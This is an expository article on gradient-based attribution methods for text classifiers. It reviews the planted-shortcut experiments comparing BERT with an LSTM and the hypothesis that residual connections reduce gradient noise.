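# Gradient-based attribution in transformers and recurrent networks

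## What gradient scores measure, and the two kinds of network compared

Gradient-based attribution methods aim to explain individual outputs of a neural network. They give each part of the input an attribution score, which should reflect how much that part mattered to the output. They compute these scores from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the input changes slightly. For text, the parts are tokens, which are the words or word fragments a sentence is split into before the model processes it.

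Attribution scores are used mainly for debugging. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) recounts how heat maps of these scores over medical images helped expose classifiers that relied on marks a doctor had left on the picture. Gradients suit this work because one backward pass through the network yields the gradient for every token. Methods that remove parts of the input one by one and rerun the network are much slower, taking up to hours for a single image according to Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Researchers have applied the same few gradient formulas to recurrent networks and transformers, which are very different families of network, and their success has differed greatly between the two.

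### From a gradient to a score

A network first replaces each token with an embedding, a learned list of *d* numbers. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of token *i*, and *y* for the output that needs explaining, say a classifier's score for "positive review". The gradient of *y* with respect to token *i* is then also a list of *d* numbers:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{i1}}, \dots, \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{id}}\right)$$

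If the embedding changes by a small amount $\delta$, the output changes by about $g_i \cdot \delta$. A heat map shows one number per token, so making one requires a rule for reducing $g_i$ to a single number. The choice of rule can determine whether the scores are useful.

The gradient norm is the length of $g_i$. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared components, and the L1 norm is the sum of the components' absolute values. For small $\varepsilon$, the largest possible increase in the output is about $\varepsilon$ times the L2 norm if the embedding moves a distance $\varepsilon$, and about $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm if each component can change by at most $\varepsilon$. Neither norm has a sign, so neither can distinguish evidence for a prediction from evidence against it.

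The gradient mean averages the signed components of $g_i$, so positive and negative components cancel. It corresponds to increasing every component of the embedding by the same small amount, which is an arbitrary direction. Gradient × input is the dot product $g_i \cdot x_i$, which has a sign and depends on the embedding as well as the gradient.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which use many gradients instead of one. The user picks a baseline input $x'$ that stands for missing information: a black image, or for text a zero vector or the embedding of some filler token. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

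$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\Big)\,d\alpha$$

In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over a few dozen to a few hundred points. The scores satisfy completeness, which means that their sum over all tokens equals the output at the real input minus the output at the baseline. Text complicates the method because most points on the line are not the embedding of any word. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) mentions later variants that try to account for this.

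SmoothGrad (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) also averages gradients, but over points around the input instead of along a line. It adds Gaussian noise to the input *n* times, computes the gradient scores for each noisy copy, and takes the mean. Smilkov's group saw little improvement beyond 50 copies on an image classifier. For text, the noise is added to the embeddings. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) used 30 copies.

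### Sensitivity and contribution

A toy model shows how far these scores can diverge. It has two tokens, A and B, with embeddings of two components each, and its output is linear:

$$y = 3a_1 - 4a_2 + b_1 + b_2$$

Let A be (0.5, 0.2) and B be (2, 1). Then A contributes 0.7 to the output and B contributes 3, so the output is 3.7. The gradient is (3, −4) for A and (1, 1) for B, whatever the input.

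| Score | Token A | Token B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, L1 | 7 | 2 | A |
| Gradient norm, L2 | 5 | 1.41 | A |
| Gradient mean | −0.5 | 1 | B |
| Gradient × input | 0.7 | 3 | B |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) for each token | 0.7 | 3 | B |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) for each token | 1.7 | 1 | A |

The norm ranks A above B, while gradient × input ranks B above A, because the two scores measure different things. The norm measures sensitivity, meaning how much the output would change if an embedding changed slightly. Moving A's embedding by 0.1 in the direction that raises the output most adds 0.5, while a move of the same size adds only 0.14 for B. Gradient × input measures contribution, meaning how much of the output each embedding produced. Replacing B's embedding with zeros removes 3 of the output's 3.7, while zeroing A's removes only 0.7. SmoothGrad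 would not change either score here, because the gradient is the same at every noisy copy of the input.

The last row shows that contribution is always relative to a baseline. When the baseline is (1, 1) instead of zero, A has the higher score, and the two scores still add up correctly (2.7, which is 3.7 minus the output of 1 at the new baseline). Gradient × input always uses a baseline of zero, regardless of the question being asked. Smilkov and colleagues give an example from vision. If black pixels have the value 0, gradient × input can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier recognised the ball.

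Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with money. Suppose capital in ten years equals 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. An extra dollar returns more in the second. But if an investor put 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars come from the first. They call sensitivity scores "local" and contribution scores "global", and they hold that an explanation usually calls for contribution. Ferrando and colleagues likewise describe the gradient as capturing sensitivity, and gradient × input as converting it into an estimate of importance.

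Ancona and colleagues proved that, on a linear model with a zero baseline, gradient × input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (a backward pass with altered rules) and two other contribution methods all agree. They also proved that outside the linear case none of these methods can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible subset of inputs. Intuitively, one number per token cannot represent an effect that two tokens have only in combination. All the methods gave equivalent results on a very shallow network for classifying film reviews, which behaved almost linearly. Disagreement between the methods therefore indicates nonlinearity, and it matters where in the network that nonlinearity is.

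### Saturation

A common nonlinearity is at the network's output, where a two-class classifier turns an unbounded score, the logit *z*, into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The sigmoid's slope, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and about 0.0025 at a logit of 6, where the probability is 0.9975. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by this slope, so for the same logit gradient it is about a hundred times smaller at a logit of 6 than at a logit of 0, although the tokens that made the model confident matter no less. In this situation, called saturation, the gradient is near zero because the output hardly changes with an input that matters.

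By the chain rule, the gradient of the output probability is the sigmoid's slope times the gradient of the logit. A saturated sigmoid therefore shrinks the gradients of all tokens by the same factor and leaves their order intact. The experiments in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* support this. Computing scores from probabilities instead of logits changed the results only for integrated gradients, where the factor varies along the path. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (2021) tentatively suggests, from a handful of cases, that the L2 norm can still distinguish tokens when every component of the gradient is close to zero. A shared factor that shrinks all the gradients could produce this effect.

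Saturation inside the network is worse because rescaling the scores cannot correct it. When some tokens act through a flat unit and others do not, the gradient at the input ranks them in the wrong order, and rescaling does not fix that order. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $y = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so the norm, the mean and gradient × input are all zero, even though *x* accounts for the entire output. Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 recover this contribution. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1.

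### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and carries a state forward from each step to the next. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, is the best-known kind. Its state has two parts: a cell state $c_t$, which serves as memory, and a hidden state $h_t$, which is the network's output at step *t*. In the form that Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give, one step is:

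$$\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_{xi}x_t + W_{hi}h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_{xf}x_t + W_{hf}h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_{xo}x_t + W_{ho}h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_{x\tilde{c}}x_t + W_{h\tilde{c}}h_{t-1} + b_{\tilde{c}}) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means componentwise multiplication. The first three lines define the gates, which are sigmoids with values between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ scales the old cell state, the input gate $i_t$ scales the new candidate content $\tilde{c}_t$, and the output gate $o_t$ controls how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. A gate close to 0 or 1 is saturated, so its response to the current token is nearly flat.

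A simple LSTM classifier bases its answer on the state after the last token. The influence of an early token therefore passes through every later step, and its gradient is a product with one factor per step. Writing $s_t$ for the whole state $(c_t, h_t)$ and *T* for the last step:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial s_T}\;\frac{\partial s_T}{\partial s_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial s_t}\;\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x_t}$$

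A transformer has no such chain. It processes all tokens in parallel through a stack of layers, and each layer has two blocks. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, Ferrando and colleagues write layer *l* for token *i* as:

$$\begin{aligned}
x_i^{\mathrm{mid}} &= x_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_i(X^{l-1}) \\
x_i^{l} &= x_i^{\mathrm{mid}} + \mathrm{FFN}(x_i^{\mathrm{mid}})
\end{aligned}$$

The attention block mixes information between positions. Each of its components, or heads, computes a weighted sum over tokens, $\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}$, where $W_{OV}$ is a learned matrix. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1; they come from a comparison of the vectors at positions *i* and *j*:

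$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q\,(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the size of the head, and the softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1. The sum over *j* covers only the current and earlier tokens in models that generate text, but it covers the whole input in BERT, a 2018 transformer from Google researchers that was the standard text classifier for years. The attention block adds the outputs of all its heads together. The feed-forward block then works on each position separately, applying a learned matrix, an elementwise nonlinearity $\phi$ and a second learned matrix: $\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \phi(xW_{\mathrm{in}})W_{\mathrm{out}}$.

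The plus signs in the layer equations are the residual connections, which add what each block computes to the block's input. The derivative of a block's output with respect to its input is therefore the identity matrix plus the derivative of what the block computes. The identity term gives the gradient a path through the layer that leaves it unchanged.

Layer normalisation complicates this. For a vector *z* with mean $m(z)$ and standard deviation $s(z)$ it computes

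$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \frac{z - m(z)}{s(z)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

with learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Adding the same number to every component of *z*, or multiplying *z* by a positive constant, leaves the result as it was. Its position matters for the gradient. Modern transformers normalise the input of each block, as in $x + \mathrm{Block}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, and the residual route stays clear. Early ones, including BERT, normalise after the addition, $\mathrm{LN}(x + \mathrm{Block}(x))$, so in BERT even the residual route runs through a normalisation at every block.

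The distance between a token and the output therefore differs between the two architectures. Depth is the number of layers, and time is the number of token positions. An LSTM classifier usually has few layers, but its gradient has to travel back through time. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* used IMDB film reviews of roughly 200 tokens, so a gradient that enters at the last word takes about 200 steps to reach the first. In a transformer, attention can link any two positions within a single layer, so the first word is no further from the output than the last, and the relevant distance is depth.

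A gradient can degrade as it passes back through many time steps or many layers. Ismail and colleagues describe vanishing saliency, in which the scores of inputs at early time steps shrink towards zero. Depth can also scramble the gradient. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found that in deep networks without residual connections the gradients at neighbouring inputs come to resemble white noise, though their analysis covers networks before training.

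### Two meanings of noise, and what makes a score good

Researchers who call gradient scores noisy may mean that the gradient differs greatly between nearby inputs, or that the scores fall on irrelevant tokens or pixels, so that the heat map looks like random speckle. Smilkov and colleagues demonstrated the first problem on an image classifier by moving along a short line between two pictures that look identical to a person. The partial derivatives for a single pixel varied widely along the line, even though the classifier gave the correct label throughout.

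Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that the fluctuation causes the speckle, which SmoothGrad is meant to reduce. They asked for further evidence and allowed that smoothing might sharpen the maps for some other reason, or that the speckle might accurately show what the network responds to. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) connects the speckle to network depth and suggests that it may reflect shattered gradients.

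Smoother gradients could plausibly make scores more accurate, but they don't guarantee it. In the toy model the gradient never fluctuates, yet the norm ranks first a token that supplied less than a fifth of the output. Scores can also be accurate when gradients fluctuate. An important token's gradient might change direction at every nearby input and still be longer than any other token's. The norm would then rank that token first every time, even as the gradient mean fluctuated. So showing that an architecture has smoother gradients does not establish that its scores identify the right tokens.

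A method's localisation is the extent to which its highest scores fall on the tokens that decided the output. Measuring it requires knowing which tokens those were, which is rarely possible with natural text. Researchers usually check instead whether the highlighted words look sensible, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, explain why this is inadequate. They separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. A judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than with no explanation. They also describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions but learn nothing about how the model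 works.

By this standard, the original evidence for SmoothGrad, that its maps looked more coherent on 200 images, is evidence of plausibility. Ding and Koehn tried to test faithfulness directly by checking whether scores stay consistent under changes to the input that should not affect how the model decides, such as replacing "nun" with "woman" and "son" with "boy" in a sentence where the next word is "she". Such consistency is at best necessary for faithfulness, not sufficient, since a method that always highlighted the first word would pass. A stronger test is to plant tokens that determine the label during training, confirm that the model depends on them, and check whether they receive high scores. This largely avoids Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using human-provided labels in tests of faithfulness, which is that such labels reflect people's ideas of what the model ought to use.

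Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be faithful everywhere, and propose instead judging how faithful a method is on particular models, tasks and inputs. Results so far do vary by model. In preliminary trials on language models, Ding and Koehn found the gradient norm much worse than gradient × input. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* found the norm almost perfect at locating planted tokens in BERT but poor in an LSTM, while gradient × input did well only in the LSTM. It suggested BERT's residual connections as one possible reason. The norm measures sensitivity, so it is surprising that it was better at finding the tokens that produced an answer, and more surprising that this was true in only one of the two networks. Does the architecture determine how good gradient scores are, and if so, which part of it is responsible?

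## The BERT and LSTM shortcut tests behind the residual-connection hypothesis

The comparison of BERT with an LSTM comes from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, by Jasmijn Bastings and four colleagues at Google Research. They wanted to know which scores would expose a shortcut, a rule that holds in a classifier's training data but would fail on slightly different data. For example, BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews learn to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". A developer who doesn't know this needs scores that rank the rating highest.

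### Planting tokens that decide the label

Bastings and colleagues invented tokens that the dataset did not contain, added them to the model's vocabulary, and inserted them at random positions into copies of real examples. The planted tokens set the label of each copy, whatever the surrounding text said. Adding the copies made each dataset 20% larger. The shortcuts came in three types:

- Single token: "#0" anywhere in the text means label 0, and "#1" means label 1.
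- Token in context: "#0" or "#1" sets the label only if a particular third token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: "#0" and "#1" are both in the text, and whichever comes first sets the label.

In the two-token types, the planted tokens were at most 50 tokens apart. The group also inserted just one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing their labels, so that a model had to learn that one token is not enough. Google's December 2022 summary of *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* illustrates this with the made-up words "zeroa" and "onea". The text "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0 because "zeroa" comes first, while "a charming and zeroa fun movie" keeps its original label of 1.

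The group planted each of the three shortcut types in three datasets, for nine combinations. SST2 consists of film-review sentences averaging about 20 tokens. IMDB reviews are about ten times longer. Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments of varying length, 9% of them toxic.

Two checks tested whether the models relied on the planted tokens. Every model trained with planted examples was at least 99.7% accurate on a test set where every example contained the shortcut. Models trained only on the original data were 50% accurate on the same test sets, which is chance, so they could not predict the label from the rest of the text. Accuracy on ordinary test data fell by 0.6 percentage points or less on average.

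These checks are strong for single tokens and somewhat weaker for the other two types. In the token-in-context test set, the third token is always present, so a model that used only "#0" and "#1" would also get 100%. The ordinary examples with a lone planted token encourage a model to use the third token as well, but the reported accuracies don't confirm that it does.

Two metrics grade each attribution method. Precision at *k* is the share of the *k* shortcut tokens that appear among the *k* highest-scoring tokens, averaged over the test set *D*:

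$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap \mathrm{truth}_k(x)|}{k}$$

Here *k* is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the shortcut tokens, so the ideal is *k*. If a method ranks one shortcut token first and the other fifteenth, its precision on that text is 0.5 and its rank is 15. Methods with signed scores rank tokens by their support for the predicted label, so a shortcut token with a strongly negative score ends up at the bottom.

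### Opposite results in the two networks

The table gives precision for the L2 gradient norm and for gradient × input, with the mean rank in brackets.

| Dataset and shortcut | LSTM, norm | LSTM, gradient × input | BERT, norm | BERT, gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.95 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 0.29 (17) |
| SST2, token in context | 0.50 (11) | 0.76 (8) | 0.99 (2) | 0.58 (17) |
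| SST2, ordered pair | 0.51 (15) | 0.92 (3) | 1.00 (2) | 0.31 (24) |
| IMDB, single token | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 0.59 (106) |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.50 (22) | 0.35 (212) | 0.87 (2) | 0.35 (214) |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.52 (50) | 0.81 (24) | 0.96 (2) | 0.50 (189) |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.37 (2) | 1.00 (1) | 0.99 (1) | 0.41 (33) |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.54 (26) | 0.68 (16) | 0.99 (2) | 0.43 (88) |
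| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.56 (13) | 0.88 (5) | 1.00 (2) | 0.47 (69) |

On BERT, the L2 norm has higher precision than gradient × input in all nine comparisons, usually by a wide margin. Its lowest precision is 0.87, for the token-in-context shortcut in long IMDB reviews. On the LSTM, gradient × input has higher precision in seven comparisons, equal precision in one and lower precision in one. The L1 norm gives nearly the same results as the L2 norm. The largest gap is for the single-token shortcut in Toxicity on the LSTM, where the L1 norm has a precision of 0.29 and the L2 norm 0.37.

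The LSTM's norm scores, however, are close to perfect for single-token shortcuts in SST2 and IMDB. On single-token Toxicity, precision is poor, but the mean rank is 2, compared with 27 for random scores, so the planted token is nearly always close to the top and often just misses first place. On the two-token shortcuts, precision stays close to 0.5 while the mean rank varies from 11 to 50, probably because the norm identifies one of the two planted tokens and misses the other. The miss is large for the ordered pairs in SST2, where a rank of 15 is below the middle of a typical sentence.

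One possible explanation is that the LSTM learned to use only one token of each pair, in which case the norm would be right and the assumed answer wrong. The gradient × input results make this unlikely for the ordered pairs, where precision of 0.81 to 0.92 means that both planted tokens usually rank highest. The evidence against this explanation is weaker for the token-in-context shortcut, especially in IMDB.

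Other methods did not reproduce the norm's success on BERT. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision there as gradient × input on all nine datasets. Using BERT's mask token as the baseline, with scores computed from logits, mostly helped, but precision still ranged from 0.47 to 0.99. LIME, which uses no gradients, hides random sets of tokens in many copies of the input and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. With 3,000 copies and an "unknown" token replacing each hidden token, it scored 0.59 to 0.88 on BERT's two-token shortcuts and 0.66 to 0.85 on the LSTM's. So these methods have trouble finding pairs of tokens in general, and the norm on BERT is the exception.

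The gradient mean did badly on both networks, scoring 0.34 to 0.46 on BERT and 0.20 to 0.60 on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the mean in 2021, found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12 to 13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm for checking a BERT classifier for simple shortcuts.

### The hypothesis and its premises

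Bastings and colleagues hypothesise that one reason for the difference between the networks is that "BERT models have residual connections, making the gradient information less noisy". They did not test this by training a BERT without residual connections or an LSTM with them, and they report no measurement of gradient noise in either network. They also concede that the gradient mean performs very poorly on BERT, which is hard to explain if only gradient noise matters.

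As an explanation of the LSTM's poor norm scores, the hypothesis needs three premises:

1. Residual connections make gradients less noisy.
2. BERT has residual connections and the LSTM lacks them.
3. Noise is what spoils the LSTM's scores.

The claim that residual connections reduce noise has independent support. *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* (2025) lists this among their known benefits, citing work by Balduzzi and colleagues on shattered gradients. That work concerns deep networks, however, and the LSTM in this comparison is shallow. According to the appendix of *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, it has a single bidirectional layer, which reads the text in both directions, followed by a small attention classifier. If noise builds up over many layers without residual connections, a network with one recurrent layer should have little of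 it. The hypothesis would need noise to build up over time steps instead, which the theory of deep networks doesn't automatically cover.

The contrast between the architectures is also imperfect, because both have additive paths. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) traced gradient-based paths through BERT and found that important information went through residual connections three times as often as through attention. The LSTM lacks residual connections around layers, but it has an additive path between time steps. When its forget gate is close to 1, the old cell state passes through a step almost unchanged. *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path* describes LSTM gates as a concept similar to residual connections.

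The hypothesis also doesn't define "noisy". If the word only means that irrelevant tokens get high scores, the hypothesis restates the result. If it means that gradients fluctuate between nearby inputs, testing the hypothesis would require comparing the fluctuation in the two networks.

### What the LSTM's gradients contain

In the same table, gradient × input on the LSTM finds the single planted token every time in all three datasets, using the same gradients as the norm. This is the most direct evidence against blaming noise, because multiplying the gradients by the embeddings could not restore information that noise had destroyed.

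Unusually long embeddings could not produce a precision of 1.00 on their own. A planted token with such an embedding would have a large dot product with almost any gradient, but the ranking depends on the sign of the dot product as well as its size. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, the dot product would be negative about half the time. The token would then fall to the bottom of the list, so precision could not get much above 0.5. Precision can reach 1.00 only if the gradient at the planted token reliably points in a direction that supports the prediction.

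Defenders of the hypothesis can make the narrower claim that noise makes the gradient's length misleading but leaves its information intact. Suppose the gradient at each token is a useful part plus a random part spread evenly over this LSTM's 300 embedding dimensions. The norm includes the whole random part, while the dot product includes only the portion along the embedding, which is typically about $1/\sqrt{300}$, or 6%, of the random part's length. Gradient × input could then work even when the gradients are too noisy for the norm to work.

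Noise explains some of the results poorly. In a 200-token IMDB review, the gradient norm misses the planted token if even one other token has a larger gradient, yet its precision on single tokens there is 1.00. Noise would therefore have to harm the results in the models trained on pairs but not in this one. On single-token Toxicity, the planted token usually ranks first or second, which suggests a regular competitor more than random noise.

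The two scores disagree sharply on the SST2 ordered pairs. One planted token usually has a shorter gradient than most words in the sentence, but its dot product is still among the top two. Either its embedding is unusually long or its gradient aligns with its embedding much better than other words' gradients do with theirs. The gradient norm measures neither embedding length nor alignment. The longer gradients on ordinary words might be noise, or the LSTM may in fact respond strongly to small changes in those words. Comparing gradients at several nearby inputs would help distinguish these two explanations.

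A hand-built network shows that the rule for turning a gradient into a score can matter even when there is no noise at all. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of several small LSTMs by hand so that their reasoning was fully known. One of them decides whether a string contains more *a*'s than *b*'s. It represents *a* as (1, 0) and *b* as (0, 1), keeps its gates fully open, and adds to its cell state at each step the amount

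$$\tanh\big(u\,(x_1 - x_2)\big), \qquad u = 0.5$$

This is about +0.46 for an *a* and −0.46 for a *b*. The final score rises with the total, and its gradient is the same for every token in the string, $\kappa\,(1, -1)$, where $\kappa$ is a positive number that depends on the total. Gradient × input is therefore $\kappa$ for each *a* and $-\kappa$ for each *b*, which is correct. The norm is $\kappa\sqrt{2}$ for every token, so it correctly shows that the tokens are equally important but not whether each one raises or lowers the score. The gradient mean is zero for every token.

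Gradient × input is not reliable on LSTMs in general. Hao also built LSTMs that look for certain pairs of letters in a string, such as an *a* followed at any distance by a *b*. All five attribution methods he tested, including gradient × input, gave wrong heat maps for at least some of his networks. In the planted-token tests, gradient × input also did badly on the LSTM with the IMDB token-in-context shortcut, where its precision was 0.35 and its mean rank was 212, compared with 161 for random scores. A rank that much worse than chance suggests that one of the planted tokens often gets a negative score, a mistake the norm cannot make because it has no sign. The norm reached a precision of 0.50 and a mean rank of 22 in the same test. The objection from gradient × input is therefore strongest for single tokens and ordered pairs.

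### Other differences between the two networks

Even if the LSTM's gradients were noisier, residual connections would be only one candidate among several for the cause. The two networks in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* differ in almost everything:

| | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1, bidirectional, plus an attention classifier | 12 |
| Parameters | 5.4 million | 109 million |
| Pretraining | Word embeddings only | Whole network |
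| Embedding size | 300 | 768 |
| Residual connections around layers | None | Around every block |
| Layer normalisation | None listed | After every block |
| Training method and learning rate | SGD, 0.03 | Adam, 0.00002 (0.00001 for Toxicity) |

Pretraining is a serious confound in comparing the two models. BERT had trained on a large body of general text before training on film reviews, while the LSTM started with pretrained word embeddings and learned everything else from the classification data. The models may therefore have learned quite different ways to solve the task, and gradients depend on the learned solution as well as the architecture. Hao found that gradient methods can give qualitatively different heat maps even for nearly identical LSTMs.

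The LSTM's attention classifier computes a weighted combination of the states at all positions, so every word has a short route to the output through the state at its own position. The gradient therefore does not have to travel back through the whole review to reach its first word. This makes vanishing saliency a less likely cause of the LSTM's poor scores and weakens the idea that noise builds up over a long chain of time steps.

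The planted tokens were new to both networks, which could affect the scores in two ways. First, gradient × input depends directly on a token's embedding, and a new token's embedding depends on how it was initialised and how far training moved it. The two networks used different training methods, with learning rates more than a thousand times apart, so their new embeddings could have ended up very different. Second, the planted test texts, as the protocol describes them, contain no decoys, which are new tokens that have no bearing on the label. If BERT's gradients were large at any unfamiliar token, the gradient norm would score perfectly without tracking importance. A test with decoys would settle this, and the training examples with lone planted tokens could serve as a starting point.

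Each published number comes from a single checkpoint and a single run. By contrast, *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) averaged over five random seeds and gave confidence intervals. It compared an LSTM with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, by masking the highest-scoring tokens and retraining. Relying on a single run casts more doubt on individual figures than on the overall pattern. Bastings and colleagues trained a separate model for each of the nine datasets, and the norm did well on BERT in every one. Chance is unlikely to explain that, but it might well explain an odd value such as the 0.35 on IMDB.

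### Later evidence

Part of the pattern has since appeared in a newer transformer. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) fine-tuned Gemma-2b, a Google language model that generates text, to do classification. They masked the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores and had a second language model fill the gaps with fluent text meant to change Gemma's answer. If the answer stayed the same, they masked another 10%, up to 50%. A better attribution method should require fewer changes, because it identifies the tokens Gemma relied on.

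On SST2, 32 to 36% of tokens had to be masked with the gradient norm, depending on which model filled the gaps, compared with 40 to 42% with gradient × input and 44 to 46% with random scores. On IMDB, the figures were 29 to 32% for the norm and 36 to 37% for gradient × input. On AG-News, a set of news articles in four categories, both methods were at about 42 to 45%, and no method did much better than random. The norm's advantage over gradient × input therefore extends beyond BERT and planted tokens, though it is smaller here and absent on AG-News. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested no recurrent network, so their results don't show whether residual connections are the reason for the advantage.

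A direct test would be to train several-layer LSTMs with and without residual connections, plant the same tokens, and compare both the scores and how much the gradients fluctuate. Nobody appears to have published one. Bastings and colleagues warn that networks with other components, or of a different size or depth, might give different results, and their 2022 summary lists the effect of "model parameterization" as future work.

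## What residual connections do to gradient noise across layers

Evidence mostly from image classifiers and calculations on untrained networks supports the view that gradients lose structure as layers are added, and that residual connections slow this loss of structure. How much they slow it depends on how strongly each layer changes its input. This is a more qualified claim than the hypothesis's premise that residual connections make gradients less noisy.

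### The gradient as a sum over paths

Write a residual layer as $x_l = x_{l-1} + f_l(x_{l-1})$, where $f_l$ is the branch, the part of the layer that the residual connection (or skip) bypasses. If $J_l$ is the branch's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, the whole layer's Jacobian is $I + J_l$. The gradient at the input of a network with *L* such layers is therefore

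$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_0} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_L}\,(I+J_L)(I+J_{L-1})\cdots(I+J_1)$$

With two layers, the product of the brackets is $I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1$. Each term is a path the gradient can take back to the input, through the branch at some layers and the skip at the others. With $L$ layers there are $2^L$ paths. A transformer layer contains two residual connections, so BERT's 12 layers give $L = 24$ and about 17 million paths. A network without skips has a single path, $J_L \cdots J_1$, which goes through every layer.

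Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, measured how much gradient paths of different lengths carry. They trained a 54-module residual network to classify small images. More than 95% of its paths go through 19 to 35 modules. To measure paths of length *k*, they ran the network forward as usual, then sent the gradient back through *k* randomly chosen residual branches and through the skip connections in all other modules. They repeated this 1,000 times for each *k*, recording the magnitude of the gradient that reached the input.

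The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of branches on the path. After multiplying by the number of paths of each length, they found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. A network they retrained using mainly these paths had an error rate of 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%. They concluded that the gradient in residual networks reaches the early layers by short paths and isn't preserved through the whole depth. *On residual network depth* (2025) repeats this account.

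The range of 5 to 17 depends on how you add up the paths. Multiplying the number of paths by their typical gradient length is right only if all their gradients point the same way. A range centred on 11 modules implies that each branch passes on about a quarter of the gradient's length. If the gradients of different paths were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the same fraction would put the centre at about 3 modules. Short paths dominate in both cases. But the paths are not separate small networks, because $J_2$ depends on the first branch's output even in the path that skips that branch.

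### Brown noise and white noise

Veit and colleagues measured the size of the gradient, while Balduzzi and colleagues studied how much it fluctuates between inputs. Their simplest network takes one number and returns one number, with 200 rectifier units in each hidden layer. A rectifier outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. They left the weights at their random starting values and plotted the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

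With one hidden layer, the plot of the derivative against the input looks like brown noise, the path of a random walk. The derivative in this network is the sum of the output weights of all the active units. As the input increases, units switch on one at a time, and each changes the sum only a little, so neighbouring inputs have similar derivatives. With 24 layers and no skips, the plot looks like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before. Balduzzi and colleagues call this shattering. The plot for a 50-layer residual network fell in between, with some visible structure left even though the network was deeper than the one without skips.

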